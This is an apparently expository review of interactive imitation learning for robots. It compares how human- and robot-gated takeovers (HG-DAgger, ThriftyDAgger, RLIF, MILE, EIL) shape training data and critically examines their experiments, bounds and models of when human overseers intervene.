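Two of the researchers collected the main data, over five rounds per task. On the real tasks, the policy trained with blending succeeded in 70 per cent of 20 runs at stowing a can in a cupboard, compared with 40 per cent for HG-DAgger. At scooping almonds into a bag, it succeeded in 50 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for HG-DAgger. The gains in simulation were smaller. Blending succeeded 27 per cent of the time against 19 on one task and 12 against 5 on another, and both methods succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on a simple pick-and-place task.

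These results suggest that blending works, but the evidence for why it works is weaker. Smith and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if the methods differ than if they don't, and they treat values between a third and 3 as inconclusive. With blending, the trajectories recorded during takeovers were 14 per cent more similar to the training data, with Bayes factors just above 3 for both groups of operators. Novices also entered fewer highly unfamiliar states, with a Bayes factor of 17. For the trained demonstrators, that factor was 0.34, almost low enough to count as evidence of no difference.

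Yet the policies improved most on the trained demonstrators' data, so avoiding very unfamiliar states can't be the main reason for the largest gains. Transitions into and out of takeovers were also 57 per cent smoother, which may have helped. The measure of familiarity is also limited because it uses only the robot's joint angles. A state with the arm in a normal posture would count as familiar even if the can had rolled away.

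Data that stay near familiar states also contain fewer examples of how to return from distant ones. This could be a drawback if the agent strays far when nobody can help it, but the experiments did not test this separately.

### Putting errors into human control

*Robotic Data Inoculation* reverses the usual arrangement. A person drives the robot for the whole run, and a learned program adds a small disturbance to each command:

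$$a_{\text{executed}} = a_{\text{human}} + \delta, \qquad |\delta_i| \le c \text{ for every component } i.$$

The disturbance stays constant for half a second, giving the person time to feel and correct it. The dataset then pairs each small error with a human response, and nobody has to wait for the agent to fail. The person supplies a command on every step, so there is no takeover and no threshold.

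Li and colleagues compared this with undisturbed demonstrations and with random disturbances. Three operators collected the data on three precise tasks: threading a USB-C cable through a port hole, balancing two cubes on a third, and pulling a key off a keyboard. The table gives success rates averaged over 5 datasets for the cable and keyboard tasks and 9 for the cube task, with 20 trials per dataset.

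| Task | Learning method | Undisturbed | Random disturbance | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | cloning | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cable | reinforcement learning | 35% | 56% | 67% |
| Cubes | cloning | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Cubes | reinforcement learning | 42% | 42% | 59% |
| Keyboard | cloning | 63% | 69% | 72% |
| Keyboard | reinforcement learning | 81% | 67% | 84% |

The improvements on the cable and cube tasks are well outside the reported standard errors, but those on the keyboard task are not. On the cube task, most corrections under the learned disturbance came while the arm was placing the cubes, which is when nearly all failures happen. Under random disturbance, many came as the arm withdrew afterwards, when they had little value.

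It's less clear that the disturbances imitate the agent's mistakes. The program is trained to maximise task success, so it isn't directly rewarded for disrupting the operator. Li and colleagues expect it to make the same kinds of mistakes as a later policy trained towards the same goal, and to make them often at first because its value estimates are poor. During collection, though, the disturbances shrank, and operators eventually succeeded more often with them than without them, so by then the program was partly helping.

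The bound $c$ also limits coverage. A small push that a person corrects within a second can't take the robot to the places an unsupervised agent reaches after 50 uncorrected errors. Takeover data can include those places if the overseer waits long enough before taking over. Li and colleagues' method needs a person's full attention throughout, and they did not compare it with takeovers, so the experiment doesn't show which gives better coverage per hour of human time.

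### When the machine decides

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two tests for robot-gated collection. The first measures novelty. Several networks each output an action, as in HG-DAgger's measure of doubt, and the software requests help if the actions differ too much. The second measures risk, defined as 1 minus a learned $Q$-function's estimate of the discounted probability that the agent will complete the task from its current state.

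The risk test is included because a familiar state can still be difficult. When the task is to thread a ring over a cylinder, a ring wedged against the cylinder's side counts as risky even though the agent has seen this position before. Removing either test lowered the success rate from 73 per cent to 49 per cent.

The user sets a target rate for requests, which was 1 per cent in the experiments. Each test fires when its score is in the top 1 per cent of scores for states the agent has visited. The software returns control when the agent's proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below its median. This condition is hard to meet, and it changes the data considerably. The table compares the method with HG-DAgger over 10,000 simulated steps, after subtracting the initial demonstrations from the reported totals of human actions.

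| Task | Gate | Takeovers | Steps under human control | Average takeover | Training runs that succeeded | Success of the final policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on cylinder | human | 124 | 1,705 | 14 steps | 83 of 83 | 57 of 100 |
| Ring on cylinder | robot | 84 | 4,153 | 49 steps | 76 of 86 | 73 of 100 |
| Block stacking | human | 201 | 2,858 | 14 steps | 124 of 125 | 56 of 100 |
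| Block stacking | robot | 153 | 4,196 | 27 steps | 111 of 120 | 52 of 100 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude from the ring task that the robot's requests for help can be at least as informative as the moments an expert would choose. Robot gating did produce a better policy there, but it also collected 2.4 times as many human labels in the same number of steps. On block stacking, it collected about 1.5 times as many and did slightly worse. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of label count. Longer takeovers also include labels for ordinary states that a brief rescue would leave out, which may explain part of the gain on the ring task.

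Failures were also more common under the robot gate, where 19 of 206 training runs ran out of time, than under the human gate, where one of 208 failed. The robot gate did not trigger in some cases where a person watching would have intervened, so its log covers more of what happens after something goes wrong.

When a person decides when to take over, the decision also depends on their attention. In a study with ten participants, each supervised three simulated robots at once. When participants had to watch all three and choose when to step in, the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session, compared with 9.2 when the software asked for help. These figures measure work done under supervision, not the quality of a policy trained on the data, but they suggest that when one person watches several robots, the takeover data leaves out some states because the person wasn't looking.

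*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a gate that doesn't depend on the agent's own uncertainty. A general-purpose model uses the camera images and the task instruction to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate fires if progress falls steadily over a short window and drops by at least a set amount, as when an object slips from the gripper. It also fires if progress shows no clear upward trend over a longer window, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp. The gate's settings stay fixed while the agent learns.

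On four simulated tasks, the gate reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the gate fires in failed runs and how often it doesn't fire in successful ones. The reported figure is the best value on a curve that trades accuracy against speed, and a gate that fires late in a failed run still counts as correct. The overseer was a fixed, already trained policy, and Li and colleagues chose the four tasks because that policy could consistently recover from the agent's frequent failures. On four real-robot tasks with a human overseer, the method matched or outperformed competing methods in most settings.

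The progress gate triggers a takeover only after it detects a drop or a stall, when the failure is already visible. The human labels will therefore show how to pick up a dropped object more often than how to hold it properly. A patient overseer creates the same bias by waiting to intervene, and the delay also causes separate problems.

A third design tries to reproduce the human's judgement of when a takeover is needed. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows simulated driving in which an uncertainty-based gate did not request help when the car in front suddenly turned, although the human thought a takeover was needed. On a later bend, it requested help that the human thought unnecessary. The paper's own gate instead learns from earlier human takeovers. It gives high scores to agent actions that differ from what the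 human did in the same state and low scores to the human's own actions, then spreads these scores to other states through the recorded transitions. Its requests should become rarer as the agent improves. Its coverage still depends on the takeovers it learned from, because human and agent actions can be compared directly only in states where the human was in control.

### Selection by a known rule

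None of these designs removes selection. The formula for $\ell(s)$ also applies to a robot gate, with the machine's rule replacing the person's. States that the gate classifies as familiar, safe or showing progress still get no human labels, so the data lack the labels that would reveal any misclassification.

Replacing a person's judgement with a software gate has advantages. The rule is the same for every overseer and isn't affected by fatigue. If the software logs the scores and thresholds, an analyst can reconstruct why each takeover began, which is impossible with a person's private judgement. But for a given score these gates either fire or don't, so the probability of a takeover starting is always 0 or 1. States with probability 0 have no labels to reweight, even when that probability is known.

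Adding a few random takeovers would help. Suppose the lane had a robot gate with A's threshold that also called the overseer on a random 1 per cent of autonomous steps. A thousand steps would then include four or five takeovers that began at the centre of the lane, each with a known probability. The gate would interrupt the overseer unnecessarily a few times, and each interruption would have to last long enough for the person to get used to the controls.

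Random requests still wouldn't produce any data at offset 3, because the car gets there only if somebody lets it drift. Hoque and colleagues did something similar for their risk estimate. Every 2,000 steps in simulation, they ran ten test episodes in which the agent acted alone, so they could train the estimate on failures that no overseer had cut short. They did the same with a physical robot that was routing a cable around pegs, where a failed run does little harm. On a public road, the overseer is there to prevent the runs that would supply this data.

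## Models of when an overseer takes over

Researchers have to guess the rule a human overseer uses to decide when to take over. They need this guess to build simulated overseers and to design algorithms that learn from the timing of takeovers. If the guess is wrong, simulations favour algorithms that suit the wrong rule, and algorithms that learn from timing make wrong inferences from what real people do.

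### Stepping in when the agent's action is worse

A simple model makes the takeover depend on the value gap. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, write it as

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{human}}) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a_{\text{agent}}) + \delta \\ 1 - \beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\delta$ is the overseer's threshold and $\beta$ is close to 1, for instance 0.95. Suppose the overseer's action is worth 10 and $\delta$ is 1. The overseer then takes over with probability 0.95 if the agent's action is worth 8.5, and with probability 0.05 if it is worth 9.5. With a 0.05 chance of takeover at each step, even a flawless agent would get through 50 steps without a takeover only 8 per cent of the time.

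The overseer judges both actions with $Q^{\text{ref}}$, which can belong to a much better policy than the overseer's own. For example, a person may see that a robot is about to drop a glass but be unable to steer the arm well enough to save it. RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) uses this difference. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then trains an ordinary off-policy algorithm on the whole log. A policy's return is then the negative of the discounted number of takeovers, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which the overseer steps in. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A cloned policy would learn to brake late, while RLIF penalises the driving that made the braking necessary.

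RLIF was tested with simulated overseers of varying skill on three tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, moving a two-legged walker forward, and moving a one-legged hopper forward. The pen scores in the table are success rates. On the other two tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
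| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With weak overseers, the timing of takeovers clearly carried useful information. On the walker, a student trained with value-based takeovers scored 103, while its overseer scored 20.

But this overseer judged the agent with a value function from training at the 110 level. When Luo and colleagues gave the same overseer a value function from the 60 level, the agent scored 67, and with one from the 10 level it scored 34. The agent never saw the task's reward, but in the first case it learned from takeovers that were based on an excellent walker's value function. How well RLIF works with people therefore depends on how well they can tell good behaviour from bad.

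The comparison with HG-DAgger also mixes the effect of the learning method with the effect of when the overseer takes over. HG-DAgger's simulated overseer took over when its action differed from the policy's by more than a threshold, so HG-DAgger never received value-based takeovers. When both methods received random takeovers, the average scores for RLIF and HG-DAgger were 35 and 38 on the pen task, 67 and 67 on the walker, and 91 and 51 on the hopper. On the pen and walker tasks, RLIF had an advantage only when it also had the more informative value-based takeovers. A method that copies a weak overseer's actions would probably still do badly with better-timed takeovers, but the experiment did not test this.

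One possible reason random takeovers sometimes worked is that RLIF started with a few recorded expert runs in which every step had a reward of 0. Random takeovers put penalties only on the agent's own steps, so the agent could reduce its predicted penalty by behaving more like the recordings.

In practice, Luo and colleagues used a relative threshold. The overseer was likely to step in if 0.97 times the value of its own action exceeded the value of the agent's action. The gap therefore had to be more than 0.3 when the overseer's action was worth 10, and more than 3 when it was worth 100, so the overseer tolerated larger mistakes when its own action had a higher value. The rule works only for positive values. If both actions are worth −10, then 0.97 times −10 is −9.7, which exceeds −10, so the overseer is likely to take over even if the agent chose the same action.

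RLIF also worked with a human overseer on a physical robot arm. After six rounds and 20 minutes of work, it fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on a second task, it unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of trials. The operator stepped in when the agent seemed to be doing poorly. Nobody compared the timing of these takeovers with the formula, so the results support the learning method more than the model of the overseer.

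### Does a smaller bound make RLIF better?

Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for RLIF. Let $V$ be a policy's expected discounted return from the start of the task, and $V^*$ the best that any policy can achieve. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how often the agent's action differs from the overseer's or the reference policy's, whichever is more often. Their bound is

$$V^* - V_{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\left(V^* - V_{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V_{\text{human}}\right) + \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

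An agent that avoids takeovers can fall short of the reference policy by at most $\delta$ on each step, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ sums these losses over the discounted future. DAgger's bound has $V^* - V_{\text{human}}$ in place of the minimum. With $V^* = 100$, $V_{\text{ref}} = 95$, $V_{\text{human}} = 90$ and a last term of 5, RLIF loses at most 10 and DAgger at most 15. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger.

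This doesn't follow, because an upper bound only limits how bad a method can be. With these figures, RLIF could lose 9 while DAgger loses 2.

Their example illustrates the problem. A task has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose the reference policy chooses the good action 80 per cent of the time, the overseer chooses it 75 per cent of the time, and $\delta$ is 0.1. On their analysis, an RLIF agent avoids avoidable takeovers if it chooses the good action at least 70 per cent of the time, and a DAgger agent does so at 65 per cent or more. An RLIF agent at 70 per cent and a DAgger agent at 90 per cent both satisfy their conditions, but the RLIF agent does worse even though its bound is smaller.

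The example was meant to show that the bounds are tight, meaning that the worst case can occur, but it contains a sign error. It adds $\delta$ to the reference policy's rate, which gives an agent that does better than the worst case the bound allows. Subtracting $\delta$ would give the worst case. The corrected example shows that the worst case is possible, but it doesn't show which policy either method will find.

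A more basic problem with the comparison is that the corollary uses "DAgger" to mean the same takeover-avoiding learner, with an overseer who judges by their own value function. The theorem therefore compares two overseers and does not cover ordinary DAgger, which copies expert labels.

The proof also uses a different gate from the experiments. It assumes a takeover is likely whenever the agent's action is more than $\delta$ worse than the reference policy's action, while the formula compares the agent's action with the overseer's own. In the example, an overseer who follows the formula tolerates an agent that chooses the good action 65 per cent of the time. That agent loses 0.35 per step, more than the bound of 0.3. Finally, the theorem assumes that its gate would never stop the overseer's own policy, so the overseer's actions can be at most $\delta$ worse than the reference policy's. This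 excludes the overseers with poor skill and excellent judgement who produced RLIF's most striking results.

The case for RLIF therefore rests on its experiments. Many policies can avoid takeovers, so *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats learning as a choice among them. Its method uses the agent's earlier policy to help choose, and is meant to improve the agent whether the takeovers are very informative or hardly informative.

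### A mental model and a cost of stepping in

RLIF's overseer compares their own action with the one the agent is about to take. A person watching a robot arm usually can't see the next action before the arm moves. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore give the overseer a mental model $\hat\pi$, which predicts what the agent will do. If the overseer has action $a$ in mind, then

$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s, a) = \Phi\bigl(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\bigr).$$

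The first two terms give the value gap the overseer expects. The constant $c$ represents the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With a gap of 1, the takeover probability is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69 per cent, when $c = 0.5$, and $\Phi(-1)$, or 16 per cent, when $c = 2$. This is a probit model, so the takeover probability rises smoothly with the gap instead of jumping at a threshold, as it does with RLIF's gate.

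Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate the two factors with a robot that moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. People step in because they expect the robot to hit the jar. They would be less likely to step in if the jar were plastic, because hitting it would matter less.

The overseer's own choice of action is also uncertain. The model assumes that people choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, so better actions are more likely but not certain. Suppose braking is worth 2 and carrying on is worth 0. The overseer then favours braking with probability 0.88. If they expect the agent to brake half the time, its expected value is 1, so the gap is 1 for an overseer who has braking in mind and −1 for one who would carry on. With $c = 0.5$, the overall takeover probability is

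$$0.88 \times 0.69 + 0.12 \times 0.07 \approx 0.62.$$

This holds even if the agent was about to brake. An overseer with a poor mental model can interrupt a good action, and RLIF's gate accounts for that kind of mistake only through its 5 per cent of unexplained takeovers.

The agent doesn't know $Q$, so MILE rewrites the formula in terms of policies. Because the overseer's action probabilities are proportional to $e^Q$, the scaling factor cancels when one subtracts their logarithms:

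$$\ln \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_{\text{human}}(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a').$$

In the braking example, $\ln 0.88 - \ln 0.12$ is about 2, which matches the difference in value. The substitution removes the need for a reward or value function, but it depends on the exponential assumption. If people chose more consistently, in proportion to $e^{2Q}$, the difference in logarithms would be 4 for the same two actions.

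Two neural networks then stand in for the unknown parts. One is the policy that will eventually control the robot, which takes the place of $\pi_{\text{human}}$, and the other is the mental model. Korkmaz and Bıyık train them together on

$$J = \lambda\, J_{\text{timing}} + (1-\lambda)\, J_{\text{action}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

At each step, the timing loss penalises wrong predictions of whether a takeover happened. It adjusts both networks, so autonomous steps also train the policy. The action loss penalises the policy for giving low probability to the overseer's corrective actions. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

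MILE had or tied for the best success rate on each of four simulated tasks after one round of at most 15 runs. Korkmaz and Bıyık also trained on two of these tasks over 20 rounds of one run. MILE matched the expert's success rate after 10 rounds and then exceeded it, while most of the other methods fell short. In a test on the drawer-opening task, they also gave those methods expert demonstrations. The imitation-based ones became competitive but levelled off near the expert's success rate.

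The simulated overseers in these experiments followed MILE's own gate, so its assumptions matched the process that produced its data, an advantage it may not have with people. In a test with a real robot arm and a human overseer, though, MILE learned to put an octagonal block through a hole with an 80 per cent success rate after four rounds of three runs. The imitation methods in that test hardly improved.

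Korkmaz and Bıyık then tested the gate itself with ten participants on the same robot. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicted no takeover. That rule would be right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time, since participants took over at a rate of about 30 to 40 per cent. Neither baseline used a different explanation of why people step in, so the study supports MILE as a predictor but provides little evidence about whether its explanation is right. Unlike the RLIF experiments, however, it does test the timing model on people.

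### What the gate can and can't identify

In MILE, the value gap can't be worked out from takeovers alone, because the gap and $c$ affect the takeover probability only through their difference. A gap of 1 with $c = 0.5$ and a gap of 2.5 with $c = 2$ both give a probability of 69 per cent. The same log could therefore come from a reluctant overseer facing a serious mistake or an eager one facing a minor mistake.

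The overseer's mental model of the agent adds another ambiguity. Suppose the overseer's action is worth 2, the agent's is worth 1, and $c$ is 1. If the overseer wrongly expects the agent's action to be worth 0.5, the expected gap is 1.5 and the takeover probability is 69 per cent. An overseer with an accurate mental model and $c = 0.5$ would take over equally often, so the timing of takeovers isn't enough to tell whether an overseer distrusts the agent or needs little effort to step in.

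Korkmaz and Bıyık set $c$ by hand for each task instead of estimating it. They do the same for a noise scale $\sigma$, which changes the formula to $\Phi((\text{gap} - c)/\sigma)$. The table gives their settings and the takeover probability that each implies when the expected gap is zero.

| Task | $c$ | $\sigma$ | Takeover probability at zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
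| Pressing a button | 150 | 200 | 23% |
| Opening a drawer | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Inserting a peg | 75 | 175 | 33% |
| Block through a hole, real robot | 70 | 100 | 24% |

The values of $c$ evidently serve partly to make the predicted probabilities fit. They adjust for log-probabilities that vary greatly in scale between tasks. The value for pressing a button is 50 times the value for landing a spacecraft, which does not reflect a real difference in effort. In the last four rows, the model also predicts frequent takeovers when the overseer sees nothing to gain.

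A wrong $c$ can distort what the agent learns. If the true value is 0.5 but the designer sets it to 2, the model will infer a gap of 2.5 from a takeover rate of 69 per cent, when the true gap is 1, and so overestimate how bad the agent's action was.

Comparisons between states are safer. Suppose one overseer takes over on 69 per cent of visits to one state and 16 per cent of visits to another. If $c$ and $\sigma$ are the same in both, the gaps differ by $0.5 - (-1) = 1.5$ noise units, whatever $c$ is. The takeover rates therefore show which state is worse, and by how much on the model's scale, but not how bad either state is. Under RLIF's gate, takeover rates give less information about the gaps, because a gap just above $\delta$ and one far above it produce the same takeover probability.

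Corrective actions can supply some of the missing information. If people choose actions with probability proportional to $e^Q$, an experimenter can infer how much better one action is than another from the consistency of their choices, and then infer $c$ from the takeover rate. But the log contains these choices only in states where the overseer stepped in, and the inference relies heavily on the exponential assumption. An experimenter could also deliberately make it harder to step in and measure how the takeover rate changes, or ask overseers about their threshold, as Zhu and colleagues did.

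Not every application needs to separate the agent's mistakes from the overseer's threshold for taking over. A robot can use the gate that Cai and colleagues train on earlier human takeovers to decide when to ask for help, without distinguishing a large mistake from an impatient overseer. The separation matters when someone treats takeovers as a measure of the agent's skill, or combines data from people with different thresholds.

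### Watching progress

The RLIF and MILE gates evaluate each moment separately, so they can miss a robot that fails slowly. In a task that gives a reward of 1 on completion and nothing before, with a discount factor of 0.99, an arm that wastes one step loses 1 per cent of its expected return. The relative version of RLIF's gate reacts when a single action lowers the expected return by more than 3 per cent. An arm that hovers in place indefinitely would therefore face only the random takeovers, whereas a person would soon step in.

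Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore make the gate depend on progress over the last $k$ steps, written $\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$:

$$P(\text{takeover at } t) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{when } \Delta_t < \delta \\ \beta & \text{when } \Delta_t \ge \delta, \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. The evidence comes from the 24 runs, described earlier, in which eight people supervised a simulated arm. To score the logged steps, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate program to do each task and used its value function as $V^*$.

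The value of the agent's current action, relative to the best action, was almost the same whether or not a person took over. The agent's recent progress distinguished the two cases better, and it was lower before takeovers for every participant and task. People seemed to respond more to a run of disappointing steps than to a single poor action.

Reaction time could also explain this result, since a person who notices one bad action but needs half a second to react will take over after the value has fallen. The participants' instructions are another possible explanation. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained participants in a protocol beforehand and describe takeovers under it as responses to failure or insufficient progress. If participants heard the same description, the result may partly reflect what they were told.

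Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections were often poor. They assumed that the trained program took over after a person's action, and divided the number of steps it then needed to reach the goal by the number it would have needed after the best action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for corrective actions and 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. Of the human segments, 83 per cent made slower progress than the trained program would have, and 30 per cent moved further from the goal.

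The ratio makes small delays near the goal look large. Two wasted steps triple the remaining time when the goal is one step away, but add only 2 per cent when it is 100 steps away. The trained program may also have learned to do the task differently, such as by grasping an object from the other side, which makes a sensible human action look wasteful. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why people's corrections diverged from the policies the agents eventually learned.

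Even so, the value-gap models do not easily explain these results. Depending on the participant, the human action had a higher estimated value than the agent's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. Under RLIF's formula with a positive threshold, takeovers that begin with a worse action than the agent's should be rare. But a person may correctly notice that a robot is stuck and still make a poor first move. *RLIF* allows for people who judge well but act badly, but its formula still assumes that they compare their own actions with the agent's before taking over.

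The fitted progress model detects setbacks but not stalls, although it was motivated by the idea that people step in when a robot stalls. A search over many settings gave $k = 9$ and $\delta = -0.158$, with takeover probabilities of 0.60 and 0.38. Because $\delta$ is negative, the higher probability applies only when the value has fallen by more than 0.158 in nine steps. If success is worth 1 and the current value is 0.8, the arm would have to end up about 22 steps further from the goal for that to happen. An arm that stands still counts as making acceptable progress, so the lower probability applies.

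It still predicted takeovers better than two alternatives. In the table, precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8% | 8% |
| Agent's action is much worse than the best | 11% | 45% |
| Progress over nine steps | 18% | 61% |

These figures imply that the progress rule predicted a takeover on about 29 per cent of all steps and was wrong on more than four-fifths of those steps. The rule is an improvement, but nobody could use it to explain why a particular takeover happened. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the data for choosing the settings and the data for testing them as held out. If they used the same data for both, the results are slightly too favourable, though a rule with so few settings is unlikely to overfit much.

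They then asked whether the model ranks learning algorithms as people do. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, and three simulated overseers supervised the same six. The Spearman correlation between two rankings of $n$ items is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly, for a correlation of 1.0, and both other models did worse. A random ordering of six items would match exactly only once in 720 attempts, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

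But swapping two algorithms next to each other in the ranking would have reduced the correlation to 0.94, and some of these neighbours may have performed similarly. Two of the six algorithms were versions of the researchers' own method, Q-OIL, and two others learned almost nothing in the available time when people supervised them. The human ranking came from only four people, so another group might have produced a different order.

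The choice of gate changes which algorithm looks best. HG-DAgger did relatively well under a gate that reacts to the value of single actions, and an algorithm that adds corrections to ordinary reinforcement learning improved under random takeovers. In the RLIF experiments, RLIF looked far better than HG-DAgger under value-based takeovers. With the four human overseers, HG-DAgger learned something within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps, and RLIF didn't. The tasks and training times differed, so the result with humans doesn't overturn the earlier one, but it is a good reason not to choose an algorithm based on one simulated overseer.

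### Which movements prompt a correction

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses data from many more people. In an earlier experiment, 120 participants each watched a robot arm place 64 shaped blocks into holes of matching colour, and could grab the arm at any time to correct it. The study yielded 3,585 corrections. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following prepared paths, some of which led slightly off target or to the wrong hole. Its behaviour therefore didn't improve with correction, which avoids one complication of ordinary takeover data.

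Wang and colleagues described the robot's motion at each moment by seven features:

- whether its velocity matches that of a smooth path to the goal
- how far its position is from such a path
- whether it is heading straight for the goal
- whether it is keeping the same direction as a moment earlier
- how clearly its motion so far reveals where it is going
- its distance from the goal
- whether its latest movement has made the total path longer than necessary

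A neural network was trained on all seven features to estimate the probability that a correction had happened by each point in the path. A second network received only the last feature, to represent models in which people respond only to inefficient behaviour. The first network predicted corrections better, particularly when the data included late ones.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on the robot's past motion as well as its current state. This is plausible and agrees with the progress model, but this comparison doesn't establish it. Both networks received the history of their features, so the advantage shows the benefit of using more features. The comparison should have been with a network that received no history.

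The researchers also removed one feature at a time, and no removal made predictions drastically worse. Taking out path efficiency or the straight-line heading made predictions worse for many corrections in the later part of the path, while taking out the distance to the goal often improved them. This last result is compatible with the progress model because progress is the change in distance, and people can attend to whether the robot is getting closer without caring how far it still has to go. The straight-line heading is related to progress because a robot that heads straight for the goal reduces its distance as fast as its speed allows.

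The timing of a correction helped the researchers infer what a participant wanted. They used the network in reverse to find which goal would make a correction at that moment most likely, and combined the result with the position and velocity of the arm as the participant first moved it. This located the intended hole more accurately than position and velocity alone when they excluded corrections from the last tenth of the path. When they included those corrections, adding the timing made the estimate worse. Many participants waited until the robot had almost finished, when the position of the gripper already revealed the goal.

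An earlier analysis by the same group found that people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot appeared more competent. MILE would predict the opposite if a robot's competence improves the overseer's mental model of it, because the expected gap shrinks. The finding is compatible with MILE if people also raise their standards for a robot that seems competent, but then $c$ no longer represents a fixed amount of effort and depends on the robot.

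## What can be inferred when the overseer does not take over

Autonomous steps usually make up most of a takeover log. HG-DAgger discards them, MILE treats them as evidence about the value gap, and RLIF treats them as steps without a penalty. Any method that uses them needs an assumption about what it means when an overseer watches the agent act and does not take over.

### No takeover as approval

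The simplest inference is that the agent's behaviour was good enough. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) based Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) on this inference in *Learning from Interventions*. They assume that there is a region of state-action combinations the overseer considers good enough. While the agent stays in this region, the overseer leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the agent leaves it, the overseer takes over and brings the agent back.

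EIL sorts the steps of each run into three sets. Suppose the agent drives for 60 steps and the overseer then takes over for 10. With the settings used in the experiments, the first 45 steps count as good and the next 15 as bad, partly because people react late. The overseer's 10 steps are examples for the agent to copy.

The agent gives every action a score $Q_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts, and takes the action with the lowest score. (This $Q$ is a cost, so low values are better, unlike the action values in the earlier sections.) Each set of steps supplies a constraint:

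$$\begin{aligned} \text{good steps:}\quad & Q_\theta(s,a) \le B \\ \text{bad steps:}\quad & Q_\theta(s,a) > B \\ \text{corrective actions:}\quad & Q_\theta(s,a_{\text{human}}) < Q_\theta(s,a') \text{ for every other action } a'. \end{aligned}$$

The boundary $B$ is arbitrary, and the experiments set it to 0. Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size, so a good step with a score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss and one with a score of −0.2 adds nothing.

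Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expert Intervention Learning*, a longer version of the same work, that this score lacks the consistency over time that reinforcement learning requires of $Q$. One step's score doesn't have to agree with the scores of later steps. If a mistake leads to a takeover 30 steps later, EIL labels the mistake as good and doesn't propagate the bad outcome back to it.

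EIL does address the problem of an agent learning to get out of bad states without learning to avoid them. Spencer and colleagues give an example with two decisions. Turning left at the first leads to a bad state, where the overseer takes over and demonstrates the better way out. An agent that always turns left and copies the way out perfectly makes no imitation errors, yet the overseer has to take over on every run. HG-DAgger can settle on this policy, while EIL penalises the left turn.

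Spencer and colleagues also prove a guarantee like DAgger's that, after enough rounds, one of the policies has a loss close to the best achievable on the states it visits. But the losses as written have no margin, so scoring every action 0 gives a total loss of zero without distinguishing good actions from bad ones. The guarantee therefore implies little about driving unless training avoids this solution, for example by requiring bad steps to score at least a fixed amount above $B$.

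### Experiments with EIL

The experiments used a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short paths at each step by scoring them on features such as curvature and distance to obstacles. It learned to drive along a straight hallway and, separately, around a sharp right turn.

In simulation, the overseer was a program that rated the agent's actions using a hand-tuned score of the same form as the agent's. It did nothing if and only if the score met a fixed threshold, so it satisfied EIL's assumption exactly. With this overseer, EIL learned faster than cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger, counting either all steps or only the overseer's.

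Spencer and colleagues then trained the real car with a human expert. The table gives the number of steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions on the right turn, and describes the policy after 24 rounds.

| Method | Human steps | All steps | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
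| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | n/a | n/a | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

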